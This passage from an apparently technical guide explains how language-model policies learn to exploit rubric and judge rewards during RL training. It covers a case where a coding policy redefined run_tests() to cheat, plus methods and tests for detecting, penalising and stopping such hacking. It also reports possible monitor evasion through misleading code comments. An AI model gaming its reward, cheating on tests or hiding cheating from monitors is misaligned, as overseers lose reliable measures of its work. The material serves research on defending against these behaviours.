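| (No training) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written directly | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Chasing the Tail | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. Chasing the Tail did best in the other two, both uncorrected win rates for the 7-billion-parameter policy. It scored below RubricArmor after corrections for length and style, which suggests that some of its advantage came from longer or more heavily formatted answers. For the strongest policy, though, RubricArmor's lead over directly written rubrics was only 0.7 points.

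Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. They compared finished policies and didn't track the training reward against a more trusted score during training. The method also finds only the defects its own judge detects. If that judge rates the claim that coffee counteracts alcohol as true, response F will pass.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

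Under a fixed rubric, a habit that satisfies a common criterion such as "well organised" earns the policy points on every prompt that includes that criterion. Shan and Shao compare exploiting a rubric this way to overfitting, because any one rubric is only an estimate of what a good answer needs. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. It scores all the responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

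Dropout, which randomly leaves out criteria, preserves the relative size of a response's lead over its group on average, but makes that lead noisier, especially if it depends on one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by a full point on a single criterion, while another leads by a quarter of a point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first response and 0.25 for the second. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than the learning of a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

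They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a more trusted one. They tested the models on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and on a set of research questions for science. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
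| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores with and without dropout are close, particularly in medicine, so dropout's main benefit is a slower decline after the peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. A developer who can check the policy with a stronger judge could get much of the same benefit by stopping at the peak, so dropout is more useful when the developer can't tell that the peak has passed.

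The gains varied with model size. At 4 billion parameters, the better setting added 3.0 points in medicine and 5.3 in science. At 1.7 billion, leaving out half the criteria made no difference in medicine. Leaving out 60% slightly hurt the largest model. Each condition had only one run, though the general pattern held across sizes and subjects.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because when one is left out, the other can still reward the same habit. If a rubric asks for clear organisation in two separate items and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored higher in both subjects and at every model size. A method that instead gave extra weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differed most scored lower than ordinary training, at 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2.

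Neither form of dropout adds criteria to the rubric, so if no criterion penalises false claims about coffee, response F can still get full marks at every step. Claude also used rubrics to score the policies, so these results don't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the answers.

### Comparing responses one criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a response's reward on each criterion is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge is a frozen copy of the original policy, so the method doesn't need a stronger model.

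They chose 100 steps after training separate policies on single criteria for stories, such as plot coherence. Each policy kept improving on its own criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The researchers tested comparisons and staged criteria separately on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For fiction, the table gives the share of contests that the trained model won against the original, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. For HealthBench, it gives the improvement in score:

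| Judgement | Criteria | Fiction win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Comparisons | All at once | 69.6% | – |
| Ratings | In stages | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons | In stages | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons accounted for most of the improvement in fiction, and stages for most of it in health. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a health criterion such as "lists all side effects" fairly well in isolation, but that plot quality is harder to score. The value of stages in fiction is less certain. When the researchers introduced the criteria in three random orders, the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%, a wider gap than that between training with and without stages.

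They also tried dropout with ordinary ratings. The win rate in fiction rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, but it fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another creative-writing test.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and preferred the story from the model trained with the full method to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence of real improvement than a higher rubric score, though the annotators didn't compare the full method with simpler rubric training.

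The extra judgements require a lot of compute. With 13 criteria, a group of eight responses requires 364 comparisons per prompt by the end of training. Motwani and colleagues suggest that larger groups could use tournaments, in which the judge compares each response with only some of the others.

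## Testing a reward before and during training

Rubrics, gates and finer scales can each fix some of a reward's mistakes, but a developer has to find them first. Before training, the developer can run four tests using only a few hundred responses from the untrained policy. The developer can then use three checks during training to look for errors that the policy has since learned to trigger.

### Label the policy's own responses by hand

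The first test uses about 300 of the policy's responses to training prompts, in complete groups. The responses should come from the policy because a check's precision can differ between models. Someone who knows the subject marks each response good or bad without seeing its reward.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the developer can compute precision and recall from the labels. For a graded reward, the developer can take every pair of a good and a bad response to the same prompt and count how often the good one scores higher. In the earlier sleeping-tablet example, the keyword check plus a tenth of the coherence score gave A 0.9, B 1.3, C 1.9 and D 1.8. Only A and D are good, so there are four pairs, and this reward ranks one of them correctly (D above B). A random reward would rank two correctly on average.

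Overall agreement with the labels can be misleading because it doesn't separate wrong acceptances, which a policy can learn to exploit, from wrong rejections. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with their panel on medical questions, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B did (91.0% to 90.4%), but it wrongly accepted 7.7% of criteria, compared with 5.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Recall alone is even more misleading, since Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly rejected only 1.0% of criteria but wrongly accepted 37.1%.

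Labelling responses by hand reveals common errors and often their cause, especially if the labeller writes a short reason for each label. It tends to miss rare exploits. If one response in 1,000 contains an exploit, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, while a training run with 512 responses per step would produce one about every second step.

### Score each response several times

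The developer then scores the same responses about five times each with identical calls, and again with small changes to the wording or layout. If repeated scores of one response vary as much as the scores of different responses in its group, most of the advantages will be noise.

The keyword part of the sleeping-tablet reward never varies, but the coherence part does, and C leads D by only one coherence point. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.8, D, the correct answer, will score higher than C by chance about one time in five.

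This test can't find an error that the judge makes every time, such as GPT-4o's consistent preference for headings and bullet points in Su's experiment.

### Count ties within groups

The developer scores groups of answers of the size planned for training and counts the groups in which every answer gets the same score. A high count means that the prompts are too easy or too hard, or that the judge gives nearly everything the same score. For example, if 90% of the policy's answers contain "dangerous", the keyword check alone gives all eight answers the same score in 43% of groups of eight.

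Adding the coherence score would break most of those ties, but the new differences might be noise. Scoring the groups again helps to check this. If a different response comes first each time, the judge isn't adding useful information.

A low number of ties doesn't mean that the rankings are right. A reward that always puts C above D never ties them.

### Try deliberately bad answers

The fourth test uses answers that nobody would want to reward. The table shows what the sleeping-tablet reward would pay if the judge rated coherence accurately and nothing else:

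| Test answer | Keyword check | Coherence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fluent falsehood ("One glass is safe because it wears off by bedtime.") | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish containing "dangerous" | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Keyword list (B) | 1 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Negated keyword (C) | 1 | 9 | 1.9 |

These rewards matter only relative to those of the good answers, which are 0.9 for A and 1.8 for D. The falsehood scores the same as A, while the keyword list and the gibberish containing the right word both score higher than A. C scores higher than both good answers. A developer who tested only the empty answer and plain gibberish would have approved this reward.

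Blank spaces and single colons still belong on the list, because real judges have accepted them. Each bad answer needs testing on many prompts, since a judge may accept it for one kind of question and reject it for another.

It also helps to change one thing at a time in a good answer and score each version. Adding headings or a sentence of self-praise shouldn't raise the score, and adding a false sentence should lower it. The false-sentence test would have exposed the gap in the sleeping-tablet rubric that gave response F full marks despite its claim about strong coffee.

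A list like this covers only the tricks somebody has thought of. To look for others, the developer can sample several hundred responses to one prompt and read the few with the highest rewards. This partly imitates how training selects for high reward, although a trained policy may write things that the untrained one never would.

For the sleeping-tablet reward, either the hand labels or the negated keyword would have exposed the problem with C before training, but repeated scoring and tie counts would not have. To repair the reward, the developer would have to add a check on what the answer claims and then rerun the tests.

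### Why a rising reward says nothing about quality

Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the reward, so the reward should rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error in the reward function. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, almost every answer eventually earned the reward, although very few were correct.

The four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues show the same problem in more ordinary training. In every run, the training judge's reward was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. The panel's reward also peaked near the end in runs with the strong judge, but it peaked around the middle of training in runs with the weak judge. A developer with only the training curves couldn't have told which runs to stop.

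### Read the highest-scoring responses and track their form

The most direct check is to read the responses with the highest rewards, because training reinforces them. Reading only the latest of these makes it hard to tell a new habit from an old one. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment of planted judge biases, recommend finding a suspicious feature, measuring how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading more closely around the steps where it increases. To test whether people can do this consistently, five of the researchers independently rated how prominent a given shortcut was in 120 responses. On average, two raters agreed 85% of the time. The raters knew which shortcut to look for, though, so the test doesn't show that they would have discovered it.

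Simple statistics can show where to start reading:

- average length, and the share of responses that reach the length limit
- repeated phrases, headings and openings
- entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choice of next token is
- for the sleeping-tablet reward, how often "dangerous" and "not dangerous" appear

In Yang and colleagues' rubric-dropout experiments, responses from late in ordinary training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late response to the science questions hit the length limit. Average entropy on those questions was 0.295, compared with 0.347 for the policy trained with dropout.

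None of these statistics is proof of hacking. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge, but they also grew to 2.8 times with the strong judge, while the policy's HealthBench score was improving. A policy can also hack by writing less, as when responses shrank to "Solution" in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A plausible false sentence changes length and entropy very little.

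### Score a fixed sample with a reference judge

At regular intervals, the developer can collect the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and score those answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The prompts should not appear in training.

Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On HealthBench-Hard, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

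The warning sign is one judge's scores falling while the other's rise, not the size of the gap between them. One judge may consistently give higher scores, but a constant difference can't make the curves move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's errors could also change as the policy's style changes. For instance, a judge that penalizes length would lower its scores as answers grew longer, even if they were improving. The researchers therefore also examined the criteria on which the judges disagreed and the text of the responses.

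The reference judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. In a run with 512 responses per step, scoring 300 responses at that price every 20 steps would add about 59% to the cost of judging, while doing so every 100 steps would add about 12%. A small sample also makes the peak hard to locate. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 300 is uncertain by almost three points either way, which is about as much as Claude's score fell in the medical run. Using the same prompts each time and waiting for several low scores before acting both reduce this problem.

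A judge from another model family may still share the training judge's faults, because judges learn from much of the same public text and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. For example, the policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b with invented refusals also fooled GPT-4.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each subject. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both verdicts, and scored it out of 100. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80 in both subjects, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the judge it was checking. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. On a different set of responses, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other judges on more than 95%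 of criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and experts also disagree, but the results are consistent with all three panel members sharing some mistakes.

If the reference judge is given the training rubric, it will overlook whatever the rubric leaves out, just as the training judge does. In some of the checks, the reference judge should therefore rate overall quality without the rubric, and a person should label a sample of the same responses.

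### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that requires no judge. It compares the policy's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when its instructions include the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

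gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, since the responses were written with the rubric's help. If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

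In all four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With the weak judge, the gap then levelled off or widened again while the training reward kept rising.

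The timing also held for larger policies trained on medical questions with the weak judge. The two peaks coincided at 7 and 14 billion parameters and were 75 steps apart at 32 billion. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward, so the gain was modest by this measure.

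The method depends on the policy writing good responses when it has the rubric, which it did in these experiments. In medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when it had the rubric, more than it gave any trained policy without the rubric.

But the gap doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although the panel usually preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. A developer could try the same method with the sleeping-tablet reward by telling the policy to use the word "dangerous" and write coherently. The gap would then close as the policy learned to do that, whether or not its warnings were true.

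### Dating the start of hacking from logs

Wang and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could find the step at which hacking began. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent receives a log of the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards at each training step, but not the planted bias or the clean reward. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy is exploiting, measures how common that feature is and narrows down when it began to spread.

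They ran it on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred, and compared it with Claude Code, a general programming agent, and with a simpler monitor that examined three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps:

| Detector | Total error, in steps | Steps outside the reference range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
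| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Simple monitor with rewards shown | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The errors for the simple monitors cover only the three runs in which they raised an alarm. The reference range spans the earliest to the latest onset that the researchers found using 12 pairs of thresholds.

The detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. Most of its error came from one run, where it dated the format bias to step 383 instead of 301. That bias spread gradually, and step 383 was still inside the reference range.

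The agent read complete logs after training had finished, so these results don't show how soon it would raise an alarm during a run. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure how often it raises false alarms. The agent also sometimes described the trick wrongly. When powered by a different Qwen model, it dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labelled it a formatting template, so a developer who relied on that label alone to repair the reward would have fixed the wrong thing.

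An agent that skips the middle of the log can be far less accurate about when hacking began. In an exploratory test with an older Qwen model, the agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that the policy was hacking but placed the onset at step 631, the last checkpoint, while the reference onset was step 116.

### Penalising or filtering flagged responses

A developer can also use a monitor during training, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward for flagged responses or by removing those responses from the update. In a December 2025 benchmark, researchers compared these interventions on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps and left a loophole in the reward. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and a policy could replace the real tests by defining its own version of the function.

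The untrained model used or attempted this trick in only 0.09% of responses. Without an intervention, the model discovered it within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

When the monitor had the true labels, a penalty reduced cheating to almost zero and filtering reduced it to 0.9%. Both resulting models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Filtering was slightly less effective because it removed successful cheating but kept correct solutions that also replaced the tests, and the model replaced the tests increasingly often.

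The researchers then tried less accurate monitors, with three training runs for each arrangement:

- **True labels with 10% flipped.** With a penalty, one of the three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%.
- **A probe,** a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was about 80% accurate during training. No run cheated with a penalty, but one did with filtering.
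- **Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.** It caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheating but flagged so many honest solutions that its accuracy was only about 50%. A penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three runs with filtering learned to cheat.

Across all the monitors, four filtering runs ended with cheating rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run. But penalties hurt programming ability more, and at equal monitor accuracy, filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized ones. When the monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, the penalty discourages good code. Under both methods, the policy programmed worse when the monitor was less accurate.

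The failed penalty run shows how to set the size of a penalty. A correct solution earned 3 points and proper formatting 0.5, so undetected cheating earned 3.5. The penalty was 3. With a monitor that caught 90% of cheating, the average reward for cheating was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which was still more than the 0.5 for an honest but wrong solution. In general, if undetected cheating earns H, an honest failure earns f and the monitor catches a share q of cheating, the penalty has to exceed (H − f)/q. Here that is 3.33, and it would be 4.29 if the monitor caught only 70%. A larger penalty also costs honest solutions more when the monitor flags them by mistake.

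Filtering failed differently. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the responses, so the few cheating responses it missed made up most of what remained and dominated the update.

The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or says that it is acceptable, and the developer removes this instruction after training. Developers hope the policy will associate cheating with the instruction and stop cheating without it. Results varied widely between runs, with some models rarely cheating afterwards and others cheating almost as much as without the intervention. The most protective prompt also reduced programming ability the most. The benchmark didn't measure whether inoculation prompting kept cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour, as it largely did in Anthropic's study.

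All of these monitors relied on information that a developer of an open-ended reward may lack. The researchers knew the loophole in advance, described similar tricks in the judge's prompt, and trained the probe on responses from models that had already learned to cheat. A monitor for a coherence reward would need a comparable description of what to look for, so somebody would have to discover the trick first.

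### When to stop, repair the reward or restart

Once a monitor's verdict affects training, the policy can gain by avoiding detection. In the benchmark's runs where cheating spread, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses. In another, the policy added more comments to its code, some of which misdescribed what the code did. The runs were too few to establish that the policy was learning to evade the monitors, but GRPO would reinforce any change that helped cheating go undetected.

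A developer who uses a monitor as a penalty or filter therefore needs another check that is not part of the reward. If the reference judge supplies the penalty, its score is no longer an independent measure. Using the judge only to choose among 30 checkpoints is much safer, because it selects from a few finished policies instead of rewarding millions of individual responses. The chosen checkpoint's score will still be slightly too high.

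Stopping training is enough when the reference score has peaked, readers confirm that the policy at the peak is good, and the developer doesn't need further improvement. The developer can then keep the best checkpoint and use the later ones as examples of what went wrong.

If the policy has more to learn, the developer can repair the reward and resume from an earlier checkpoint. The repaired reward should first pass the original tests and give low scores to the exploiting responses from the log. Resuming from the latest checkpoint is risky because the habit may be nearly universal by then. If 95% of responses contain it, all eight responses contain it in 66% of groups of eight, and GRPO has no alternative to reinforce in those groups. The checkpoint should also be well before the estimated onset of the habit, since even the best detection agent dated the onset of one bias 82 steps late.

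If the reward was wrong from the first step, it makes sense to restart from the untrained model. The sleeping-tablet reward ranks C above D before training begins, so even an early checkpoint may have been trained towards the dangerous answer.
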